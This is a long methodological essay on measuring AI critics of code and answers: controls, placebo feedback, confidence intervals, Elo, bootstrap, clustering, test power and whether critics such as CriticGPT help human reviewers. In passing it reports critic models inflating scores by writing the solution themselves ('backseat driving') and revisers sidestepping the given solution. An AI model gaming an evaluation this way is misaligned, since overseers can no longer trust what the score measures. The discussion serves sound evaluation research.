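Effect of the critique = pass rate with the critique − pass rate without it

Zhang and colleagues do not report such a control for c-CRAB. Suppose Claude Code would pass 10% of the tests if told only to improve each pull request. Claude Code's review comments would then have added about 22 percentage points and Codex's about 10. The gap would still be 12 points, but Claude Code's comments would look more than twice as helpful as Codex's, rather than 1.6 times as helpful. The control rate may well be close to zero for tests that require a specific word, and higher for tests of crashes, which a reviser is more likely to notice without review comments.

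As a control, Yang, Harris and colleagues compared revisions guided by their smallest critic with revisions by the same model without any critique. The critiques raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points when the task was to plan meetings and by 9 to 11 points when it was to speed up programs. Both conditions included a revision, so the extra attempt alone does not explain the gain.

*EnGRICH* (2026) has a model sample several candidate answers, select among them and edit them using critiques, then measures the improvement over the model's direct answers. Sampling and selection could raise the score by themselves, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the critiques alone. A suitable control would use the same sampling and selection, then ask for an edit without a critique.

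Leaving out the critique changes the reviser's instructions as well as the information it has. A message that looks like feedback may prompt a model to try something different even if the message contains nothing useful. To control for this effect, an evaluator can give the reviser a placebo critique with the same layout but no information about the error.

In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) ran this kind of test on small coding models that were repairing their own failed programs, using feedback from failed tests rather than from a critic. The models had four attempts at each of 40 difficult cases. With feedback about the real error, they produced a program that passed the visible tests in 10 cases. With placebo feedback, which had the same form but lacked the relevant content, they did so in 12. Without the placebo, it would have been easy to credit the error reports with all ten repairs.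 İşcan did not test whether the two kinds of feedback were equally good, and larger models may use error reports better.

### The same idea in mathematics

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores critiques of solutions to mathematical and multiple-choice questions. A model reads a solution, criticises it and writes a corrected version, and the score is the share of corrected versions with the right final answer. Because the same model does both jobs, a poor score could result from weak criticism or weak revision.

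The researchers wanted to improve on tests that only check whether a critic correctly judged a solution right or wrong. When people read critiques from one such benchmark, they rated about a third of those with the right verdict as low quality. A critic can reject a wrong solution for a reason unrelated to the actual mistake.

About half of RealCritic's 2,093 solutions are correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. The six models tested had average scores from 55.1% (GPT-4o) to 65.6% (o1-mini). They corrected many wrong solutions but also made correct ones wrong, especially on specialised science questions.

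The 50% baseline is too easy, however, because a model could also ignore the solution and answer the question afresh. Tang and colleagues adjusted their instructions and checked the output to discourage this shortcut. They also report how well each model answered the questions directly, which provides a better comparison:

| Model | Answering directly | Criticising and correcting another model's solution |
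|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |

All six beat the 50% baseline, but four would have done at least as well by ignoring the solution they were given.

When the models criticised their own solutions, five of the six got worse, by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points on average. Only o1-mini improved, by 3.3 points, and that gain is doubtful. Its direct answers scored 20.1% on a set of college mathematics questions where every other model scored at least 40%. Since o1-mini was strong on other mathematics, something like answer format may have lowered its starting score. The models all date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models correct themselves.

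A fair test should not force a reviser to make good answers worse. In their earlier work on summaries, Saunders and colleagues had every answer revised, but then used the model's own quality score to choose between the revision and the original.

### Small critics for larger coding agents

*Steer, Don't Solve* uses repairs to evaluate critics that advise a coding agent while it works. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic reads what the agent has done and points out problems such as repeating a failed command. It gives general guidance and leaves the code to the agent. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter critic first to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, then on pairs of its own critiques in which an AI judge had preferred one for being correct and clear.

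The table shows the share of 500 real software problems that each agent solved:

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

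Comparing the trained critic with both an untrained critic and no critic shows how much of the improvement comes from training. GLM-4.7-Flash gained 14.2 percentage points with the trained critic, but it gained 8.2 with the untrained one. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the untrained critic than alone, so its improvement depended on the training. The researchers reduced random variation by starting every run with a critic from the same steps as the run without one. However, they reported the better of two settings for each critic, which slightly favours the critics over the agent working alone.

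Some of the benefit may come from the critic reminding agents to submit before they run out of steps, rather than from finding errors. Each agent had 150 steps, and after step 100 the critic was instructed to recommend submitting any useful work. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in only 36.0% of its runs alone, but in 70.4% with the untrained critic. A control that sent only a fixed reminder to submit would show how much of the gain came from submitting in time. Such reminders can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-120B, which already submitted in 95.2% of its runs without a critic.

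A critic can also raise its score by solving the problem itself. Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the problems with detailed advice from Claude Opus 4.6, and 26.8% when Opus gave only general guidance. But in 23 of 50 problems the researchers examined, more than 30% of the lines in Qwen's final solution came directly from the critic. With general guidance, this happened in only one. The researchers call this "backseat driving". Such copying may be fine for a customer who only wants working code, but the score then measures the critic's ability to write code as well as to find errors.

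### Training critics on the results of revision

*Steer, Don't Solve* did not use repair success to train its critics. The training data included critiques from failed runs because the researchers thought success depended more on the agent than on the critic. Other researchers have trained critics on simpler signals or on the revisions themselves.

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, reward a model only for judging correctly whether a program works. That judgment is easy to check, but a model can earn the reward with a poor explanation, which is the weakness Tang and colleagues found in verdicts.

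Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, reward a critic based on whether its critiques lead to better revisions. The critic writes four critiques of each answer, and the model that wrote the answer revises it five times using each critique. An AI judge compares every revision with the original twice, swapping their order to avoid favouring a position. This gives ten comparisons per critique, with a tie counting as half a win. If the revisions win seven, tie one and lose two, the critique's reward is (7 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.75. Training makes critiques with higher rewards more likely.

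The researchers tested the critics on conversation, summaries, questions, mathematics and code, with GPT-4 as the judge. They also measured how often the tested programs were correct on MBPP, a set of short Python problems:

| Revision guided by | Preference for the revision | Correct programs on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 72.6% | 37.2% |
| Untrained Llama 2 7B critic | 70.8% | 36.2% |
| The same critic trained to prefer better-rated critiques | 72.3% | 36.4% |
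| The same critic trained on the results of revision | 81.1% | 39.7% |

Preference counts a tie as half a win, so 50% would mean that revising made no difference on average. Revisions guided by the untrained critic scored well above 50%, but they were slightly worse than revisions made without a critique. The critic trained on revisions improved on revision without a critique by 8.5 percentage points in preference and 2.5 points in correct programs. The original programs were correct 35.8% of the time.

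Training on ratings of the critiques themselves helped much less. In a separate comparison with a newer Llama model, people preferred the critiques of a critic trained this way to those of two untrained critics, but the resulting revisions were about equally good. Yu and colleagues found that such critiques were often thorough but vague about what to change.

A reward based only on the final revision can still credit a critique for an improvement the reviser made on its own. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues therefore have an AI judge read the original answer, the critique and the revision together. The judge scores whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it and whether that part of the answer improved. In writing and research tasks, a critic with 8 billion parameters trained this way led to better revisions than an untrained critic with 120 billion. It also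 did better than critics rewarded only for the quality of the critique or only for the quality of the revision. The method again relies on an AI judge, which can make errors, but writing tasks have no tests to run instead.

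## Whether a reported gain could be chance

Critics' scores come from limited samples of programs, raters and runs. Repeating a test with another sample would shift the scores a little, even with the same critics. A reported gain is good evidence of a better critic only if it is larger than these shifts usually are.

### The intervals around CriticGPT's results

McAleese and colleagues give three preference rates for programs with detected bugs, each with a 69% confidence interval. Most researchers use 95% intervals. A 69% interval extends about 1.02 standard errors on each side of the estimate, where the standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited number of similar items would give. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it is about 1.93 times as wide.

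For CriticGPT against ChatGPT, the published interval extends 3.1 percentage points on each side of 62.7%. Multiplying that margin by 1.93 gives 6.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 69%.

| Comparison | Preference rate | 69% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% | 57% to 69% |
| CriticGPT over people | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% | 58% to 67% |
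| People assisted by CriticGPT over people alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% | 56% to 65% |

A rate of 50% would mean raters had no overall preference. All three of the wider intervals exclude 50%, and the rates are 4.2 to 5.6 standard errors above it. Luck in the choice of programs is therefore a poor explanation for CriticGPT's lead.

The figures do not show whether CriticGPT alone writes better critiques than people who use it. Its rate against unassisted people is only 2.4 points higher than the rate for people who use it. If the two rates were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 9 points. The rates are probably somewhat correlated because both use human critiques as the baseline. That would narrow the interval, but it would have to narrow a great deal to exclude zero.

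Reporting 69% intervals is acceptable if they are clearly labeled, as they are here. The author checklist for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reproduced in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), allows error bars of one standard error if they are labeled as such, but recommends two.

### Elo scores and ties

McAleese and colleagues also summarise preferences as Elo scores, a system that chess players use for ratings. If critics A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is:

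1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal Elo scores correspond to a preference rate of 50%, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to about 91%. A preference rate of 62.7% therefore corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.627 ÷ 0.373), or about 90 points, with a 95% interval of about 47 to 137 points. On inserted bugs, where raters preferred CriticGPT to people more than 80% of the time, the lead is over 240 points.

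Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, so adding 1,000 to every critic's score would change nothing. Elo is convenient when raters have compared many critics but not every pair equally often, because a program can find the scores that best fit all the comparisons at once.

The Elo fit assumes that critics can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better. On detected bugs, CriticGPT leads people by about 91 points and leads ChatGPT by about 90. An Elo scale built from those two results would put ChatGPT and people level, and would predict that raters comparing the two prefer each half the time. If raters instead preferred ChatGPT's critiques to human ones 60% of the time, perhaps because length matters more to them in that comparison, no set of scores could match all three preference rates, and the published scores would be a compromise.

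The Elo calculation counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which can hide how often raters see no difference. A rate of 62.8% could come from 62.8 wins and 37.2 losses in every 100 comparisons, or from 42.8 wins, 40 ties and 17.2 losses. In the second case, the critic wins 71% of the comparisons that have a winner, but raters see no difference in two out of five comparisons. Ties also make results less variable, so with the same number of comparisons, the interval in the second case is about a quarter narrower.

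### The bootstrap

No simple formula gives the uncertainty of an Elo score, so McAleese and colleagues used the bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating the test. With 450 comparisons, it works like this:

1. A program draws 450 comparisons at random from the original 450. It puts each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. The program recalculates the score from this new set.
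3. It repeats the first two steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval.

The bootstrap is rarely necessary for an ordinary average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide for people who test language models, recommends a formula instead. If a critic catches a share p of n independent bugs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For scores that can fall between 0 and 1 on a single item, such as F1, the evaluator should calculate the standard error from the spread of the item scores, because the formula above tends to make the confidence interval too wide.

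Fiedler recommends that a bootstrap draw whatever unit matches the design of the test. If two critics reviewed the same bugs, for example, the bootstrap should draw bugs and keep both critics' results for each bug together. McAleese and colleagues describe their method only as a nonparametric bootstrap, so it is unclear whether they drew comparisons, programs or contractors. The choice matters because one contractor's form, with four critiques of one program, produces up to six comparisons that are not independent evidence.

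### Testing c-CRAB's ranking

Zhang and colleagues ranked four reviewers by how many of c-CRAB's 234 tests passed after a coding agent followed their comments. Claude Code led with 75, ahead of Devin with 58, PR-Agent with 54 and Codex with 47. The ranking has no confidence intervals, but we can calculate them from the counts.

Claude Code's pass rate of 32.1% has a standard error of √(0.321 × 0.679 ÷ 234), or 3.1 points. For Codex, at 20.1%, the figure is 2.6 points. If the two had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.1² + 2.6²), or about 4.0 points. Their scores are 12.0 points apart, so the gap is about three standard errors wide. The same calculation for every pair gives:

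| Pair | Difference in points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code and PR-Agent | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Code and Devin | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Devin and Codex | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| PR-Agent and Codex | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Devin and PR-Agent | 1.7 | 0.4 |

A difference is usually called statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when two systems are equally good. Claude Code's leads over Codex and PR-Agent are significant. The differences among the three lower reviewers are not, so their order could easily change with another 234 tests.

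Checking whether two intervals overlap is not a reliable substitute for this calculation. Claude Code's 95% interval (26% to 38%) overlaps PR-Agent's (18% to 28%), but the difference between the two reviewers is significant.

### Six chances to be wrong

The 5% risk of a false result applies to a single comparison, but comparing four reviewers with each other takes six. If all four were equally good, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one pair appeared different.

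The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons. Dividing 5% by six gives 0.83%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.64 standard errors. Claude Code's lead over Codex still exceeds the threshold, but its lead over PR-Agent no longer does.

Larger leaderboards call for more caution because they contain more pairs of tools that could differ by chance. The main results of *CodeReviewBench* cover 15 tools, or 105 pairs. Even if all the tools were equally good, about five pairs would appear different at the usual 5% significance threshold.

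A company that decides in advance to compare its new critic only with its old one can keep the threshold of 1.96. If it compares the new critic with six others and publishes the best result, it should raise the threshold to account for all six comparisons.

### Using the fact that everyone took the same test

The calculation above treats the reviewers as if they had worked on different pull requests. In fact they all reviewed the same ones, and a problem that is hard for one reviewer is often hard for another. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by looking only at the items on which two reviewers had different results. If b tests passed only with the first reviewer's comments and c only with the second's, McNemar's test measures the gap as:

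(b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

For Claude Code and Codex, b − c is 75 − 47 = 28, and b + c is at most 72. The two reviewers have 122 passes between them, but only 97 tests passed for any of the four reviewers, so at least 25 tests must have passed for both. That leaves at most 50 that passed only for Claude Code and 22 that passed only for Codex. The gap is therefore at least 28 ÷ √72, or 3.3 standard errors. If every test that passed for Codex also passed for Claude Code, the gap would be 28 ÷ √28, or 5.3 standard errors.

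By the same reasoning, Claude Code is at least 2.6 standard errors ahead of PR-Agent and at least 2.2 ahead of Devin. Both minimums exceed 1.96, but neither reaches the stricter threshold for six comparisons. We can be confident that Claude Code's reviews did better than Codex's on this kind of test, and fairly confident that they did better than PR-Agent's or Devin's.

Pairing the results by test doesn't establish the order of the lower three. Devin's lead of 11 passes over Codex would reach 1.96 standard errors only if Devin also passed at least 37 of the 47 tests that Codex passed.

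For scores of any kind, Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The correlation measures how closely the two systems' scores rise and fall together across items. If it is 0.5 and the systems' standard errors are equal, pairing halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of items would. Miller calls this a "free" reduction and recommends that researchers publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. CriticGPT's preference rates already have this advantage, because the same contractor compared critiques of the same program.

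### Errors that come in groups

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. Two bugs in one pull request often are not, because a reviewer who misunderstands the change may miss both. Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each cluster has m items and the correlation between results in the same cluster is r, the variance of the average grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)r

If r is 0, the factor is 1 and clustering makes no difference. If r is 1, the factor is m, and a pull request with 12 bugs provides no more information than a pull request with one.

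Suppose a benchmark has 2,600 findings, 12 from each pull request, and r is 0.1. The factor is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1, so the 2,600 findings give as much information as about 1,240 independent ones. The correct confidence interval is 45% wider than one that ignores clustering. Qodo's test has 580 issues from 100 pull requests, an average of 5.8 each. They would give as much information as about 390 independent issues if r were 0.1, and about 240 if it were 0.3.

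Evaluators can estimate r from their own results, and it varies a lot. Miller compared standard errors with and without an allowance for clustering on three tests of language models:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Increase in standard error | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 times | About 0.5 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 times | About 0.3 |
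| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 times | About 0.1 |

The last column is calculated from the formula and is approximate because the clusters vary in size. The 9,622 questions in DROP give only about as much statistical precision as 1,000 independent questions would.

For a paired comparison, r should be calculated from the differences between the two critics' scores. It is often smaller than the r for one critic's scores, because a pull request that is hard for both critics lowers both scores and changes the difference little.

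Bugs in the same repository can also form a cluster. c-CRAB has only 1.27 tests per pull request, so clustering by pull request hardly matters. But its tests come from 67 repositories, with about 3.5 tests per repository. If r is 0.1, the factor is 1.25, and the minimum gap between Claude Code and Codex falls from 3.3 to about 3.0 standard errors, which still passes the threshold for six comparisons.

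In *CodeReviewBench*, clustering varies by tool. Before filtering, the data contain 2.0 pull requests per repository for Copilot but 21.5 for Graphite. With r at 0.1, a thousand of Copilot's reviews would count as about 900 independent ones, and a thousand of Graphite's as about 330. The researchers limit the clustering by keeping at most 50 pull requests for each combination of author, repository and tool.

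They then use a bootstrap that draws whole days, so that an event affecting every review on one day does not count as hundreds of separate observations. This gives a typical standard error of half a percentage point and separates 61% of the pairs of tools. It does not fully account for a repository that contributes reviews on many different days. The precision also exceeds what a buyer can use, because a tool's score typically changes by 1.8 points from one month to the next. Qodo's product changed during the measurement period, and 66% of its data came from an old version that scored 13 points lower than the new one, so even a narrow interval around its average score does not describe either version.

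### When raters and repositories count as clusters

An evaluator should treat raters as clusters if the aim is to predict what programmers in general would think. Another test would use other raters, so the interval should include the differences between them. This isn't necessary if the aim is only to describe the judgement of four particular people.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, had four maintainers from three repositories review 296 AI-written pull requests, an average of 74 each (METR, 2026). If the correlation between one maintainer's verdicts were 0.1, the factor would be 1 + 73 × 0.1 = 8.3, and the 296 verdicts would carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. Even this calculation is optimistic, because three repositories are too few to estimate how much repositories differ, and adding pull requests from the same three would not fix that.

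Having each rater judge both critics removes the effect of strictness, but the result still depends on who took part if raters differ in taste. For example, some may like long critiques while others dislike them.

This matters for CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT if the bootstrap ignored differences between contractors. Clustering would have to multiply the variance by about 4.5 to bring the lower end of the 95% interval down to 50%. If each contractor supplied 20 comparisons, r would need to be about 0.18, and contractors' individual preference rates would then commonly range from about 42% to 83%. Contractors probably differ somewhat, but the differences would have to be very large for the interval to reach 50%.

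Kumar's intervals for SWE-PRBench may have a similar problem. Each model has 300 results, from 100 pull requests reviewed with three different amounts of context. If the bootstrap drew the 300 results separately, it treated three reviews of the same pull request as independent. In that case, if the correlation r between those reviews is 0.5, the correct intervals would be about 1.4 times as wide.

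Kumar concludes that the top four models, with scores from 0.147 to 0.153, are indistinguishable. Wider intervals would strengthen that conclusion but weaken the evidence for the gap between fourth place (0.147) and fifth (0.113). Small technical choices also matter when scores are this close. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 11 answers in a format the program could not read, and each scored zero. Leaving them out would raise Haiku's score by about 0.006, as much as the gap between first and fourth place.

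### How many errors a test needs

An evaluator can work out the necessary size of a test before running it. The calculation depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on the power of the test, which is the chance of getting a significant result if that difference is real. For two critics that catch shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, tested on separate sets, each set needs about this many errors to reach 80% power:

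n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Distinguishing a recall of 30% from one of 35% takes about 1,400 errors for each critic, since n is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many errors.

If both critics review the same errors and their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 700 errors are enough to compare them. In a similar example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

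Most public benchmarks for code review are smaller than this. One of the smallest is LangChain's ReviewBench, which contains 64 issues, according to Hollon (2026), in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*. The larger *CR-Bench-v2* has 584 pull requests with one known defect each, and a subset of 174 drawn from a more carefully checked source. The table shows the smallest improvement over a recall of 30% that each benchmark would detect with 80% power, ignoring clustering:

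| Benchmark | Known issues | Separate sets of this size | Same set, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's ReviewBench | 64 | 24 points | 17 points |
| *CodeReviewBench*, expert key | 136 | 16 points | 11 points |
| *CR-Bench-v2*, checked subset | 174 | 14 points | 10 points |
| c-CRAB | 234 | 12 points | 9 points |
| *CR-Bench-v2*, full set | 584 | 8 points | 5 points |

A small benchmark can still reveal a large difference between critics, but it may not be enough to detect a small one. Suppose one critic's true score is 5 points higher than another's, and an evaluator tests each on a separate set of 136 issues. The measured difference would have to be about 11 points or more to be statistically significant, so the evaluator would usually miss the improvement. A significant result in the right direction would make the improvement look at least twice as large as it is.

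A small test is equally weak evidence that two critics perform the same. *CodeReviewBench* tested a simple review agent with three combinations of language models, and each version found exactly 48 of the 136 issues. But the versions found different numbers of issues in 34 of the 50 pull requests. The standard error of each score is 4.1 points, so if the versions had reviewed separate sets of pull requests, the 95% interval for the difference between two of them would extend about 11 points either way. *CodeReviewBench* suggests that the agent's method of searching the code limited what all three could find, and rightly calls this a hypothesis.

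### Variation from one run to the next

A critic can catch a bug in one run and miss it in the next, so part of the uncertainty in its score comes from the critic itself. Miller splits the variance of a score into the part due to differences between questions and the part due to differences between repeated answers to the same question.

Suppose a test's bugs range evenly from those that a critic never catches to those that it always catches. For a single run, differences between bugs contribute 1/12 to the variance per bug and differences between runs contribute 1/6, or twice as much. If the critic reviews each bug K times and the evaluator averages the results, the second part shrinks to 1/(6K):

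| Runs per bug | Variance per bug | Width of the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/6 | 82% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 71% |
| 6 | 1/9 | 67% |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 58% |

The first few repeats help most. In another of Miller's examples, a comparison on 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points or more with one answer per question, and 7.5 points or more with ten. Further repeats would help little, because the 198 questions might still be unrepresentative.

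When a model is run several times on each issue, the evaluator should average the runs for each issue and calculate the standard error from those averages, because the repeated runs are not independent. LangChain's benchmark runs each model three times, which gives 192 results for its 64 issues. At a recall of 30%, treating these results as independent would give a 95% margin of about 6.5 points. If run-to-run variation made up two thirds of the variance, as in the table, the correct margin would be about 8.4 points. With one run per issue, it would be about 11 points.

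Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most likely next word each time, does not solve the problem. Kumar used this setting and warns that scores can still vary slightly between runs, because model providers do not guarantee identical answers. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test, a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly at its normal temperature would always get it right at zero, and a model with a 40% chance would always get it wrong. In Miller's example, this removes the variance between runs but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is no smaller than with one run at the normal temperature, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it. The change can also shift the average score, so the evaluator would be measuring a different system from the one customers use.

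When a benchmark has several stages, the output of each can vary between runs. In c-CRAB, the reviewer might write different comments on a second attempt, and the coding agent might repair the code differently when given the same comments. Repeating only one of these steps would not measure the variation in the other.

### Picking the winner on the test data

Developers usually try many prompts, settings and versions of a critic. The best of these scores on the test set tends to be too high, as in the earlier example of GitHub's reviewer combinations.

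Suppose a developer tests ten equally good prompts on the same 234 bugs, and each has a true recall of 30%. The standard error of each score is 3.0 points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would overstate true recall by about 4.6 points on average. Because the prompts are tested on the same bugs, their scores are partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest score would be about 3.3 points too high. An ordinary confidence interval around that score does not correct for this bias.

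LangChain's prompt experiment illustrates the risk that a reported gain is due to chance. A model called Luna scored lower than expected at first, and Hollon saw in its runs that it tended to report a few findings and stop. Luna then got a more detailed review prompt and more reasoning effort. On 20 of the benchmark's 59 tasks, its F1 score was 0.32, higher than those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3.

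The detailed prompt probably helped, since it addressed a weakness visible in the runs. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because the 20 tasks contain only about 22 issues and belong to the benchmark whose results prompted the change. Opus and Kimi kept their original prompts, so the result does not show that Luna is the better model, and Hollon does not claim that it does. A stronger design would improve each model's prompt on some tasks, then compare the models on others that nobody had looked at.

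McAleese and colleagues used inserted bugs to choose which version of the less-trained ChatGPT to test, and detected bugs to compare it with CriticGPT. Any luck in the choice would therefore not carry over to the comparison.

Choosing the measure after seeing the results creates the same problem. *CodeReviewBench* ranks tools by precision, by recall and by three combinations of the two with different weights. Ten of the 15 tools rank in the top five on at least one of these measures, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a high ranking by picking the measure that favors its product. The researchers use F1 by default and let readers change the weights to see how the rankings change.

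### What to report

A reader can judge whether a gain might be chance if the evaluator states:

- the number of errors, programs, repositories and raters, as well as the number of comments or comparisons;
- the difference between the critics with its confidence interval, calculated from paired results if they reviewed the same items;
- the confidence level, and how the evaluator calculated the interval, including what a bootstrap drew;
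- which sources of variation the interval covers, since one based only on sampling leaves out an AI judge's mistakes;
- how many times each critic ran, and how the evaluator combined the runs;
- how many critics, settings and measures the evaluator tried, and whether the final test used fresh data;
- the smallest difference that the test could reliably have detected.

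## Whether critics help the people who use them

The scores discussed so far mostly describe what a critic writes. OpenAI built CriticGPT to improve the judgements of the people who read its critiques, and a high score does not guarantee that it does. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- The critic finds errors.
- A person with the critic finds more errors than a person without it.
- The person's final judgement of the answer is right more often.

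A critic that finds errors does not necessarily help its users find more of them, because they may already notice the same errors. Even if users do find more errors with the critic, they may also believe more invented ones. For example, suppose a grader has to accept or reject 100 programs, 20 of which are faulty. The critic reports the real bug in 16 of the faulty programs and an invented bug in 24 of the 80 sound ones.

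| | Grader alone | Grader with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Sound programs accepted | 76 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Correct decisions | 86 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

With the critic, the grader catches 50% more faulty programs but makes fewer correct decisions overall, because it also rejects more sound programs. An experiment that counted only the faulty programs caught would make the critic look like a clear success. The critic might still be worth using if accepting a faulty program does much more harm than rejecting a sound one, but an evaluator has to count both kinds of error to judge that.

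### Finding flaws in summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether people find more errors with a critic's help. Reviewers read a summary that answered a question about a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, then listed as many flaws as they could. Each question had three summaries: one written by a model, one written by a person, and one in which the same person deliberately included a subtle flaw. Six people worked on each question, two per summary, one with the critic's help and one without.

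The people with help saw up to eight critiques by the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each was. They could copy a critique into their review with one click and then edit it. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

People given many critiques might simply accept bad ones. To check this, the researchers asked the authors of the misleading summaries whether reviewers had found the planted flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid:

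| Reviews of misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Each detection rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 18-point gap is about 2.5 times its own standard error and unlikely to be chance. The share of criticisms that were valid barely changed, but people with help wrote more criticisms, so the figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

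Finding the extra flaws took little additional time. In an earlier trial, people working alone found 0.74 flaws in 6.3 minutes on average. With four critiques they found 1.06 in 5.8 minutes, and with eight they found 1.31 in 6.3 minutes.

This is good evidence that the critiques helped people find flaws, but weaker evidence about whether they improved people's final judgements. People who saw the critiques rated the model's summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 for people who didn't. Nobody had established the correct ratings, so the lower ones could be more accurate or just reflect the number of complaints on the screen.

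Saunders and colleagues had first tried to measure judgement more directly by asking people to compare answers. They treated the combined opinion of five unassisted people as the truth. Critiques written by people made a single judge significantly more accurate. The model's critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been chance, though comparisons did get faster. This measure also worked against the critiques, because a judge who changed their mind over a flaw that all five people had missed would count as wrong. The researchers dropped the design because detecting any effect took too much labelling.

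### Contractors working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues tested teams that paired a contractor with CriticGPT by filling in the review form with CriticGPT's critique before the contractor started. The contractor could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited the wording or added comments.

Other contractors then rated the finished critiques. The results for programs with detected bugs were:

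| Who wrote the critique | Comprehensiveness | Hallucinated bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Comprehensiveness ratings describe the submitted critique, so a higher rating does not show that the contractor understood or checked the errors the critique reports. A contractor who submitted the pre-filled critique without reading it would get the same score as CriticGPT, and so would appear more comprehensive than a contractor working alone.

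The reduction in false and trivial claims is better evidence that people contributed. CriticGPT can also make fewer such claims by writing shorter critiques, but it then leaves out more real problems. The teams managed this tradeoff better than CriticGPT did at any length setting, so the contractors must have been fairly good at choosing which comments to delete.

Teams of contractors and CriticGPT still wrote critiques with more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than people working alone, so CriticGPT introduced some mistakes that people would not have made by themselves. A useful variation would be to have contractors write their own review before seeing CriticGPT's critique. The evaluator could then count how many real errors they added after seeing it and how many false ones they accepted.

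### Choosing the correct program

Both experiments measured the critiques that people wrote. McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critics help people reach the right verdict, using problems like those in programming competitions, each with a set of tests that determines whether a solution is correct.

1. The researchers sampled many solutions to hard problems from ChatGPT and paired solutions that passed the tests with solutions that failed.
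2. An early critic about the size of GPT-4 wrote critiques of both solutions. It wrote only one for each and did not use CriticGPT's search procedure.
3. Contractors read the solutions and critiques and had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution. They could not run the code.

Guessing would be right half the time. The contractors were slightly more accurate with critiques than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

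The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing power. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to problems this hard, but the critic had only one attempt to find the bug and usually failed. They did not test whether much more computing power would help. If they are right, the critic failed to find the errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would use good critiques.

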